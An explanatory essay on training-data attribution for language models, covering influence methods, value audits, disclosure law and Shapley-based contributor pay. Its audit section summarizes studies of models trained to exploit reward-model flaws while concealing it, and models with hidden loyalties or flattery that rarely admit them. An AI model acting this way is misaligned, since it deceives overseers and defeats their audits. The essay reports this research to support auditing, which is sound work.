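For example, suppose a model refuses a certain request 10 percent of the time, and each round of training samples eight replies to it. There is a 43 percent chance that none of the eight is a refusal. If all eight receive the same reward, a procedure like Olmo 3's discards the prompt and the model learns nothing from it. If one early refusal had received a high reward and raised the refusal rate to 30 percent, the chance of sampling no refusals would be only 6 percent. That one reply would affect how often later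 rounds include a refusal to learn from.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by scoring one round at a time. Within a round the replies are fixed, so they can use the same gradient dot products as TracIn. Their target function is

f = average of [advantage · log p(reply given prompt)]

where the advantage is how much better a reply did than expected. A reply gets a positive score if training on it makes better-than-expected replies more likely. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, since they leave out everything that happens in later rounds.

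Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, follow the effect across rounds. Removing a reply shifts the parameters slightly, and each later training step changes that shift:

new shift = (I − η·H) · old shift + effect of the changed replies

where η is the step size and H is the Hessian for that step's batch. The first term carries the shift through later training, as unrolling does. The last term accounts for the different replies that the shifted model would write. The longer view can reverse a score. In a simulated moon landing, some actions looked harmful within their own round but helped the final model.

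Shixuan Liu and colleagues tested the scores by retraining two simulated robots and sampling new actions after each change. The table shows the linear datamodeling score, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Four-legged robot | Running robot |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the changed actions | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Full RL-IF | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Following the shift clearly helps, though the correlations are still low. Accounting for the changed actions added almost nothing, and leaving them out saves computation. But the test covered only two consecutive rounds, so the changes had little time to build up, and the theoretical argument for ignoring them assumes a learning rate that keeps shrinking. Shixuan Liu and colleagues say that the changed data could matter more in other settings. Rare behaviors, like the refusal that appears in one reply out of ten, seem worth testing.

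Both groups also trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to be less toxic. In each round, Hu and colleagues dropped the replies with negative scores, roughly half of the total, which cut total training time to about a quarter. Shixuan Liu and colleagues report training more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as Hu and colleagues' method. The scores are evidently useful for choosing which replies to train on, but neither experiment tested whether the scores correctly predict what the model would have become without a particular reply. Both experiments used a training algorithm called PPO, and Hu and colleagues leave GRPO, a newer one, to future work.

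## Could attribution support an audit of a model's values?

An auditor of a model's values tries to establish what the model will refuse, favor or conceal, and where those tendencies came from. The auditor can ask three questions about the training data, and each needs its own standard of proof.

- Which data should someone inspect first? The scores only have to turn up problems faster than random sampling, a keyword search or a judge model would. A person reads the flagged examples afterward, so a wrong score costs a few minutes.
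- Did a named source, such as a dataset, a website or a contractor, cause a behavior? The answer could ruin a reputation or lead to a fine. It requires a retraining test with random controls and several runs.
- Is the developer's account of its training true? The evidence has to hold up even if the developer is lying, so scores that only the developer can compute don't count for much.

Current attribution methods can help an auditor decide what to inspect, but they can't establish whether a developer's account is true. They can support a finding about a named source only if someone can also retrain the model, which in practice limits such findings to fine-tuning data for open models.

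### What an auditor needs

Gradient-based scores require the model's weights and its training data. TracIn and SOURCE also require checkpoints, and a retraining test requires the training code and enough computing power to run it several times.

| | Olmo 3 | Open-weight models such as Llama | Closed commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public | Not released |
| Training data | Public | Not released | Not released |
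| Checkpoints from during training | Public | Rarely released | Not released |
| What outsiders can attribute | Anything they can afford to score | Effects of data they add themselves | Almost nothing |

Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes how Matlin and colleagues could trace a model's social reasoning from outside the company that built it. According to Ai2, such work had mostly happened inside large labs that keep their data and checkpoints private.

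Attribution takes a lot of compute even with an open model. Scoring a whole fine-tuning dataset is now feasible, but even Matlin and colleagues' large project covered less than half a percent of Olmo 3's pretraining documents. Results from an open model also may not carry over to the closed models that most people use, since even open models often differ in which examples matter most.

### Choosing what to read

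The best evidence that attribution could support such an audit comes from preference labels. Min and colleagues used their scores to flag 100 labels, and reviewers judged nearly half of them wrong. A reviewer checking labels at random would have to read about 360 to find as many errors. Goodfire also used its scores to find preference pairs in OLMo 2's training data that looked mislabeled.

If the highest-scoring examples look harmless, the auditor can't conclude that the rest of the data is harmless, because the examples that caused the behavior may have scored low, or the cause may be spread over thousands of ordinary examples.

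Attribution also has to start from a known behavior. An auditor who suspects a model has a hidden loyalty, but doesn't know to whom, has to find that out by other means before tracing the loyalty to training examples. Goodfire's attempt to group training pairs without first naming a behavior only partly succeeded.

### What text matching can establish

OLMoTrace, a free tool from Ai2, searches training data for exact copies of a model's words instead of estimating influence. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, applied it to all the training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct, about 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so all copies of a phrase are next to each other and a search can jump to them without reading the rest. Tracing a typical reply takes about 4.5 seconds on an ordinary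 server without GPUs.

The tool finds the longest stretches of the reply that appear word for word in the data. It keeps the longest and most unusual, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply, and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

That procedure works better for tracing a quotation than a refusal. "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request" is about a dozen tokens long, so OLMoTrace would keep only one stretch of it. If the sentence appears in thousands of training examples, the tool picks ten at random. Those ten show that the sentence was in the data, but they are no more likely than the other copies to have taught the model to refuse, and they may have nothing to do with explosives. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues themselves warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output.

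A missing match is also weak evidence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on passages of 7 tokens. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it fell 30 to 45 points behind on a measure of how high the true source ranked, because each new name breaks the match. Paraphrasing a refusal would also break matches.

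Matching is more useful for checking a developer's account of its training data. If a model reproduces a long, unusual passage that doesn't appear in the data the developer handed over, the developer probably left something out. But finding no such passage doesn't confirm that the account is complete, because a model reproduces very little of the text it was trained on.

### Searching for a hidden objective

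In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers tested how much an audit benefits from access to a model's weights and training data. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the reward models that score its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

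This is a good argument for giving auditors more access, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of the training data. The successful teams also had the weights, and they used sparse autoencoders and behavioral tests as well as the data. The data were also unusually revealing, because most real training data won't contain a description of the problem. Marks and colleagues had created the objective partly by training on invented documents that described the reward models' flaws, so a team that searched for this topic could read about it. A good search can find such documents without an estimate of how much each one influenced the model.

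*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and most rarely admitted it when asked. An AI agent investigated each model, then made ten guesses at its behavior. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right 35.5 percent of the time. The rate rose to 58.0 percent when a second model wrote many different passages for the audited model to continue, but sparse autoencoders hardly helped.

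None of the 13 sets of tools included the training data, so AuditBench can't show how much the data would have helped. Its results do suggest how an attribution tool could fail to help. Some tools produced accurate clues that the agent didn't use because it rarely called the tool, couldn't separate the clues from noise, or drew no conclusion from them. An auditor could have the same trouble with a correct list of influential examples, especially if the examples look as ordinary as the recipes and math problems that weaken refusals. Sheshadri and colleagues released their training data, so one could give the agent a keyword search of the data, then attribution scores, and see which raises its success rate more.

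### Blaming a named source

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether WildJailbreak, one of the safety collections in Olmo 3's SFT data, made the model refuse the pipe-bomb request. The auditor could repeat SFT and the later stages without WildJailbreak, using several random seeds, and compare the resulting models with ones trained without the same number of other prompts. This test doesn't require scoring individual examples, although scores could help decide which data sources to test.

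The result might still be hard to interpret, because Olmo 3's SFT data contain about 60,000 other safety prompts, which could teach the model to refuse by themselves. If the model still refuses without WildJailbreak, the auditor has shown that WildJailbreak wasn't necessary, but it may still have contributed. Training on the general data plus WildJailbreak, without the other safety prompts, would show whether WildJailbreak was sufficient. If it was sufficient but not necessary, the auditor should publish both results, because "WildJailbreak caused the refusal" would be too simple.

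An auditor usually can't repeat pretraining, so they must rely on attribution scores alone. These scores miss too many of the documents that support even a simple fact, so they don't justify accusing a website or an author. But a high score could justify examining a source more closely, and perhaps running an experiment with a smaller model.

### When only the developer can compute the scores

For a closed model, a regulator might ask the developer to run the attribution and report the results. The developer has a reason to understate the influence of any source that would embarrass it. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) studies whether someone with much less computing power than the developer could check such a report.

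Retraining the model on random subsets of the data and checking how well the developer's scores predict the results is not enough to show whether the scores are honest. In the earlier example with refusal demonstrations A, B and C, even the best possible weights missed every result by 0.15, for an average squared error of 0.15² = 0.0225. If a dishonest developer halves the weights and adjusts the intercept to fit, the error rises to about 0.036. A regulator who measures an error of 0.036 can't tell from that number alone whether the developer cheated or refusals are just hard to predict.

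Karchmer and colleagues compare the error of the reported scores with the lowest error that any scores could reach. A method by Saunshi and others can estimate this lowest error without finding the best scores. The method involves training models on pairs of data subsets that overlap to different degrees and measuring how closely the results in each pair agree. If the effects of the examples simply add up, agreement rises in a straight line with the overlap. A bend in the line indicates interactions, such as two examples duplicating each other, which no set of individual scores can capture.

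This takes many training runs, so the protocol makes the developer do most of them:

1. The regulator sends the developer a long list of random subsets, with a random seed for each, and secretly marks some of them for checking.
2. The developer trains a model on every subset and returns all the models along with its attribution scores.
3. The regulator repeats the marked runs and rejects the scores if any model doesn't match.
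4. If they all match, the regulator uses the returned models to estimate both errors, and rejects the scores if the gap between them is too large.

A developer who fakes many of the models will probably fail the spot checks. One who fakes only a few may pass them, but Karchmer and colleagues prove that a few fakes can't distort the estimate enough to matter.

The number of runs the regulator needs grows with 1/ε², where ε is the largest gap the regulator will accept, and doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. In the example, halving the weights produced a gap of about 0.014, so ε would have to be around 0.01 to detect it. That means on the order of 10,000 training runs for the regulator and a million for the developer, leaving out constant factors. With ε = 0.1, the regulator would need only about 100, but the halved weights would pass. This may be reasonable for a small classifier, but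 even 100 full training runs are infeasible for a large language model.

An honest developer could also fail the check. The protocol compares the reported scores with the best possible ones, and influence functions for language models often produce scores far from the best. A regulator could allow for this by accepting a larger gap, but that would also leave more room to cheat.

More fundamentally, the protocol begins with a training set that both sides have agreed on. It can show that the scores are right for that set, but not that the developer trained the released model on it. An auditor with the checkpoints and the exact order of the data could test this more directly by rerunning a short, randomly chosen stretch of training and checking whether it leads from one checkpoint to the next. This test needs no attribution scores, but the developer would have to hand over the data.

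Even correctly computed scores can mislead if someone has manipulated the model or the data to produce them. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) showed in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* that an adversary can systematically alter influence scores. They worked with logistic regression, where influence functions are most reliable, so a large network is unlikely to be safer.

The people who supply data can also interfere. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang and Deng, 2024), suppliers altered their data to raise its scores. One of the two methods, which exploits the tendency of unusual examples to get high scores, increased the payments based on those scores by 185 to 643 percent. Harmful data altered to get a low score would be a greater threat to an audit. The experiments didn't test this, but an auditor who relies on one published scoring method gives a malicious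 supplier a known method to design data against.

### What the law requires

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish individual training examples or attribution scores.

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies this to every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. They don't have to disclose specific works or the exact mix of sources. Private datasets from other companies mostly need only a general description unless their existence is already public. A purchased set of preference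 labels could easily fall into this category, and it is the data an auditor interested in refusals would most want to examine.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether the provider used a particular work. Compliance started slowly. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries and had found only five by January 12, 2026, none from a major provider.

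Enforcement began on August 2 of that year, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

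Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when other information is insufficient. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* set out what access the Commission may demand for an evaluation, including source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can demand as much access as the provider's employees have. Training data isn't on the list, and the power concerns access to the model, so it is unclear whether the Commission could use it to obtain the training examples. An evaluator with the weights but not the data could test what a model refuses but couldn't trace the refusals to specific examples.

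AB 2013 has applied since January 1, 2026, to generative AI systems available to Californians. It requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics, all of which describe whole datasets. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists them in full. They include the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, whether the developer cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic data. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources, one of which is information from users and human trainers. Refusal demonstrations written by people would presumably fall under that heading, along with everything else those people wrote.

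xAI is disputing even this much disclosure, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment and that a partial account of its sources could help its rivals. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026. The appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, so the law remains in force for now.

Lawsuits can make developers disclose individual works where these laws don't. In a copyright case against Meta, the company had disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. In September 2026, the judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Better attribution scores wouldn't have settled whether the disclosure was complete, because they can only rank data that a developer has already produced.

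## Could attribution decide what data contributors are paid?

Attribution could help divide money among a few large data suppliers, provided the developer can retrain the model with each supplier's data left out in turn. It can't yet set fair pay for individuals. More accurate attribution scores would solve only part of that problem, because a person's influence on a model is a poor measure of what they deserve.

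### Who shapes a model's values?

Some contributors never meant to train a model, while others do it as a job.

| Contributors | What they supply | Usual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Writers of web text | Much of the pretraining data | Nothing |
| Publishers and online platforms | Archives and users' posts | License fees |
| Annotators | Demonstrations and preference labels | Hourly wages or a fee per task |
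| Red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave | Attacks and examples of failures | Wages, contract fees or bounties |
| Authors of written principles | Rules for judging answers | Salaries |
| Members of the public in consultations | Votes and comments on those rules | A small fee for their time, or nothing |

The evidence on pay is uneven. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) reports no known payment to writers of web text and cites rates of about $1 to $50 an hour for annotation in 2023. The last three rows reflect common practice rather than survey data. A license fee may not reach the writer. For example, Reddit has a deal with OpenAI, but Reddit's users wrote the posts.

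Public consultations are the newest of these sources. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Each participant's vote affected the model only through the final list of principles.

### When a model writes the safety data

Many safety examples have no human author. In OLMo 2's preference data, language models wrote the answers and GPT-4o graded them. People still shaped the grades, including whoever wrote the grading instructions and the annotators whose work had trained GPT-4o. Paying those annotators for their effect on OLMo 2 would mean following their influence through two models:

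person's influence ≈ sum over generated examples of [effect of the person's data on the example × effect of the example on the final model]

The first effect depends on GPT-4o's training data, which OpenAI hasn't released. Both effects are also estimates, so their errors multiply. Reading the examples wouldn't help much, since subliminal learning shows that a model can pass on a trait through text that never mentions it.

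An attribution method can't score a written principle that never appears in the final model's training data. A rule against helping with violence, for example, may appear only in the instructions to the model that grades the answers. The developer could instead measure the rule's effect by generating the data again without it and retraining, which might be affordable for a dozen rules but not for 1,000 people's votes.

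### The case for Shapley payments

Suppose the three refusal demonstrations A, B and C belong to different owners, and the developer has $800 to divide among them, or $100 for every 10 points the demonstrations added to the refusal rate. Under Shapley values, the owners of A and B would get $300 each and the owner of C would get $200. Under leave-one-out scores, the owners of A and B would get nothing, because each demonstration could replace the other.

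The four axioms sound sensible as rules for pay. The payments add up to the whole pool, equal contributions earn equal pay, a useless contribution earns nothing, and pay for two products is the sum of the pay for each. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, build a royalty scheme on them. Whenever a user pays for some output, they measure how much more likely each combination of owners' data makes that output:

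v(S) = log p(output | model trained on S) − log p(output | model trained on public-domain data only)

They compute each owner's Shapley value φ from v, set negative values to zero, and pay owner i this share:

share of owner i = φᵢ / sum of all owners' φ

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that converting the values into shares weakens the argument from the axioms. The values are measured in log-probability rather than money, so they have to be rescaled to add up to what the user paid. But any set of positive scores can be rescaled this way, so requiring the payments to add up no longer rules out alternatives to the Shapley value.

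In their main test, they fine-tuned an image generator on different combinations of works by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The largest share generally went to the artist whose style the image imitated. A simple measure of visual resemblance would probably pass this test too. In a similar experiment with company logos, they asked for logos of brands that appeared in none of the four owners' data, and the four shares were nearly equal. They consider this result reasonable, but the scheme would pay four owners for a logo that none of them helped produce.

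Exact Shapley values take too much computation unless there are only a few owners. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) therefore estimates values for whole data sources, using 64 random orderings of the sources and retraining a stand-in for the real model. Wang and colleagues also expect their scheme to work best with a few owners, and they suggest scoring only a sample of the outputs.

The developer also wants a share, so Wang and colleagues suggest counting it as one more player, without whom nobody's data is worth anything. If the $800 were revenue to be split among all four, the developer would get $500 and A, B and C would get $100 each, even though C's data alone added only a third as much as A's or B's alone.

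### Copying a contribution

If A's owner registers a copy of A under a second name, the model refuses no more often than before, but three identical demonstrations now share the $600 that the pair used to share. Each gets $200, so A's owner collects $400 and B's share falls to $200. If A's owner held ten registrations, they would collect $545 and B would get $55.

*A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives an example of this problem in which one of two sellers raises her share of the payment from a half to two thirds by copying her own data. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that copying never lowers a seller's total Shapley payment, as long as contributions have diminishing returns and a copy adds nothing new.

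These are the payments to A's owner, B and C under several rules:

| Rule | Before copying | After A's owner adds one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | $300, $300, $200 | $400, $200, $200 |
| Shapley with a similarity penalty | $150, $150, $200 | $100, $50, $200 |
| Banzhaf | $300, $300, $200 | $300, $150, $200 |
| Banzhaf, rescaled to pay out $800 | $300, $300, $200 | $369, $185, $246 |

*A Marketplace for Data* proposes the similarity penalty. The version here halves a contributor's payment for every other identical item in the pool. Copying is no longer profitable, but A and B each lose half their payment from the start because they are alike. A's owner could also copy A, losing $50 but reducing B's payment by $100, which a competitor might consider worthwhile.

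Han and colleagues show that the Banzhaf value leaves the copier's total unchanged after one copy. But B still loses half its payment, and $150 of the pool goes unspent. Rescaling the payments to use up the pool makes copying profitable again. *A Marketplace for Data* proves that if sellers are anonymous, no rule can always pay out the whole pool and also resist copying.

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proposes grouping near-identical data into clusters and valuing each cluster instead of each account. In experiments on artificial classification data, attackers who submitted duplicates or near-duplicates earned 1.74 times what they would have earned honestly under ordinary Shapley values, and 0.96 times under the new method.

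Clusters don't fully solve the problem here. A, its copy and B would form one cluster worth $600. If the platform split that equally among the three accounts, A's owner would get $400 again. If it split the money equally between the two owners, each would get $300, but the platform would have to know that one person owns two of the accounts. Burnat and Davidson's proof that the method is safe assumes that the split within a cluster doesn't reward extra accounts.

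An owner can also profit by splitting data without copying anything. Suppose a refusal depends on two texts with different owners, so each owner gets half the money. If one owner cuts their text into two files and the refusal depends on both, there are now three essential files, and that owner gets two thirds. A similarity check won't catch this because the two files don't resemble each other. Burnat and Davidson suggest checking identities or linking accounts in other ways.

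The developer could use the same trick. If it registered its code and its computers as two separate players, its payment in the earlier example would rise from $500 to $633.

### Noisy and negative scores

Scores can be unreliable even for honest contributors. Wang and Jia found that scores for small amounts of data are mostly noise. A single person's effect may also shrink as the dataset grows.

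Errors in the scores don't average out over many payments if negative scores become zero. Suppose 100 of 1,000 annotators improved the model and have a true score of 1, while the other 900 had no effect. If each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, about half of the 900 will get a positive score by chance. Together they would receive about 77 percent of the money. Even with errors a tenth as large, they would receive about a quarter. Such a scheme would also encourage people to register lots of worthless data and get paid for whatever scores above zero by chance.

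Setting negative scores to zero also breaks the rule that pay for separate products should add up. An owner whose data helps one output and harms another equally would be paid for the first and lose nothing for the second. In Wang and colleagues' language experiment, a collection of European Parliament proceedings had a negative value for medical text, probably because much of it isn't in English. Charging its owner for that would be unreasonable, and few people would supply data if they could end up owing money. But someone who deliberately submits harmful data should be treated differently from someone whose data is in another language.

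### Who chooses the target function?

Wang and colleagues' target function credits training data for making an output more likely, whether or not the output is good. If a model explained how to build a pipe bomb, the royalties would go to people who contributed texts about explosives. A developer who wants to pay for data that teaches good values has to define good behavior first, and contributors who share that definition will tend to earn more.

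Details that seem purely technical matter too. Diehl and Wilson point out that Shapley values depend on how well a model does when trained on very little data, which is often unclear. For example, a regression with 100 variables has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records. An analyst could use another kind of regression for these small subsets or treat them as worthless. One software package for valuing data ignores subsets of fewer than five examples by default.

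Suppose the developer decides that a model trained on a single demonstration is too unreliable to count, and assigns it a refusal rate of zero, the same as an untrained model. The results for larger subsets stay the same. The Shapley payments become $233 for A, $233 for B and $333 for C, so C goes from the lowest-paid contributor to the highest-paid. Neither definition is obviously wrong. A developer that both pays the contributors and runs the calculation could pick the definition that favors some of them, so the others would need a way to challenge its choices.

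### Influence and desert

Suppose ten annotators judge whether a chatbot should tell a nurse which dose of a common drug is dangerous. Nine prefer a refusal, and the tenth prefers a careful answer, as medical experts would. If the target function measures agreement with the other labels, the tenth annotator gets a negative score and no pay. The same label may be the most valuable of the ten if the target function instead measures over-refusal on a test written by the experts.

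This kind of mistake occurs with real scores. Many of the labels that Min and colleagues' method flagged as damaging were correct, so cutting pay for those labels would penalize people who had labeled correctly.

Once annotators knew that agreement paid better, they would also have a reason to guess the expected answer instead of giving their own judgment. That would be especially harmful in a public consultation, which is meant to find out what people think. A participant whose side loses the vote may have almost no influence on the model, despite having spent as much time as anyone else.

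Red-teamers can do valuable work without changing the model. If a week of attacks finds no weakness, that is useful evidence that the model is safe, but it produces no failures to train on, so the red-teamers would earn nothing for it if pay were based on influence scores.

Influence may not create a debt. Kandpal and Raffel, who favor paying data creators, describe a software engineer who learns from a blog post, makes a product much faster and gets a promotion. Few people would say the engineer owes the blogger part of the raise. One can reply that a company copying billions of posts into a commercial product is different, but that reply depends on the scale and purpose of the copying, not on which post had the most influence.

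### Copyright pays for copies

Courts have so far mostly rejected the idea that training on a work gives its owner a claim on the whole model. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if it is easy to get the work out of it. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases. US courts haven't yet decided when a model contains a copy, but in November 2025 a German court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, a decision now under appeal, and an English court found that an image generator was not itself a copy of the images it was trained on.

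A model trained on a book may not contain a copy of it. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B can produce nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from a short prompt, and given 50 tokens from anywhere in the book, it has over a 95 percent chance of reproducing the next 50 exactly. But Lemley and Cooper report that many models produced no significant part of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, even after thousands of attempts. They conclude that those models hold no copy of the novel in any meaningful legal sense, though better extraction methods could change this. They think works that appear only once in a thousand attempts probably don't count as copies either.

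An influence score could rank the two books in the opposite order. An essay about a robot that disables its off switch might shape how a model talks about shutdown even if the model never repeats a sentence of it. Models do repeat stock refusals word for word, but US copyright doesn't protect short phrases. People who write principles would also have trouble, because copyright protects the wording of a rule and not the idea. Lemley and Cooper call their own conclusion unsatisfying as policy.

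The copies developers make for training are a separate issue. US developers defend them as fair use, while the prevailing view in Europe relies on an exception for text and data mining, according to Stober and Dornis's *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025). European rights holders can opt out of that exception, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency*. Two federal judges in California ruled in 2025 that training on books was fair use, although one stressed that the plaintiffs had given too little evidence of harm to their market. A Delaware court rejected the fair use defense for a legal research tool that competed with the source of its data. Market harm can therefore matter in court, but it is different from a work's influence on a model.

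In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one of the California cases, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books. The judge had accepted the training as fair use but not the company's library of pirated copies. The payment was therefore for how Anthropic got the books, and the amount for each book didn't depend on whether it had shaped Claude's values.

### Paying without attribution

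Flat fees like this are simple, but they also reward copying. If A, B and C shared the $800 equally, each would get $267. If A's owner then registered a copy, that owner would get $400 and the other two $200 each, the same as under Shapley. The Anthropic settlement limited this problem by covering only books with a formal copyright registration, but no such register exists for refusal demonstrations.

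Wages suit annotators and red-teamers better than attribution-based pay. An hourly rate pays an annotator who thoughtfully disagrees with the majority as much as one who agrees, and a developer can still check the quality of the work by reading it. But wages give workers no share of the profits if the model succeeds, and they can't easily cover web text that someone wrote years ago for another reason.

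Kandpal and Raffel estimated what such text would cost if developers had to pay people to write it. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. Under these assumptions, a novel would cost $150. Even at these rates, the training data for most of the 64 language models they studied would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training itself. For three of the ten companies they examined, the data would have cost more than a year's revenue.

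Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text would cost roughly $9.5 billion by the same method, assuming four tokens make three words. A 100-word refusal would cost 21 cents, and 110,295 of them, one for each safety prompt in the SFT data, would cost about $24,000. Replacement cost therefore gives almost no weight to the examples that most directly teach a model to refuse. It measures only labor, which Kandpal and Raffel deliberately price low. Their method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, while its 15th edition actually cost $32 million.

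They suggest royalties to avoid such large upfront payments. Royalties still need a rule for dividing the money, and the music industry is trying several. According to Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*, the startups Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse promise to track how much each song influenced an output, while LANDR and others divide the money by how much each contributor added to the dataset. Klay, another music company, has agreements to train only on licensed music.

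For text, collecting societies could negotiate licenses for many authors at once, as they already do for songs on the radio. A levy would go further and charge every AI developer a fixed share of revenue. Many European countries already add a small charge to the price of devices that can copy music and films, and pass the money on to artists. Either system could pay authors who can't prove that a model used their work, but the society would divide the money by its own rules, which may favor established authors over people who post on forums. Forum posters are also hard to identify, since most web pages don't record their authors in a form that software can read.

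The economists Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Glen Weyl and colleagues argued in 2018 that society should treat data as labor, and that the people who produce it need something like unions to bargain with technology companies. The three demonstrations show why bargaining together matters. The developer can tell A's owner that it has B, and tell B's owner that it has A, so neither owner can demand anything. If both owners threaten to withdraw together, the developer could lose 60 points of its refusal rate, worth $600 in the example. But the threat affects only future training, and it is weaker if the developer can have an existing model write replacements.
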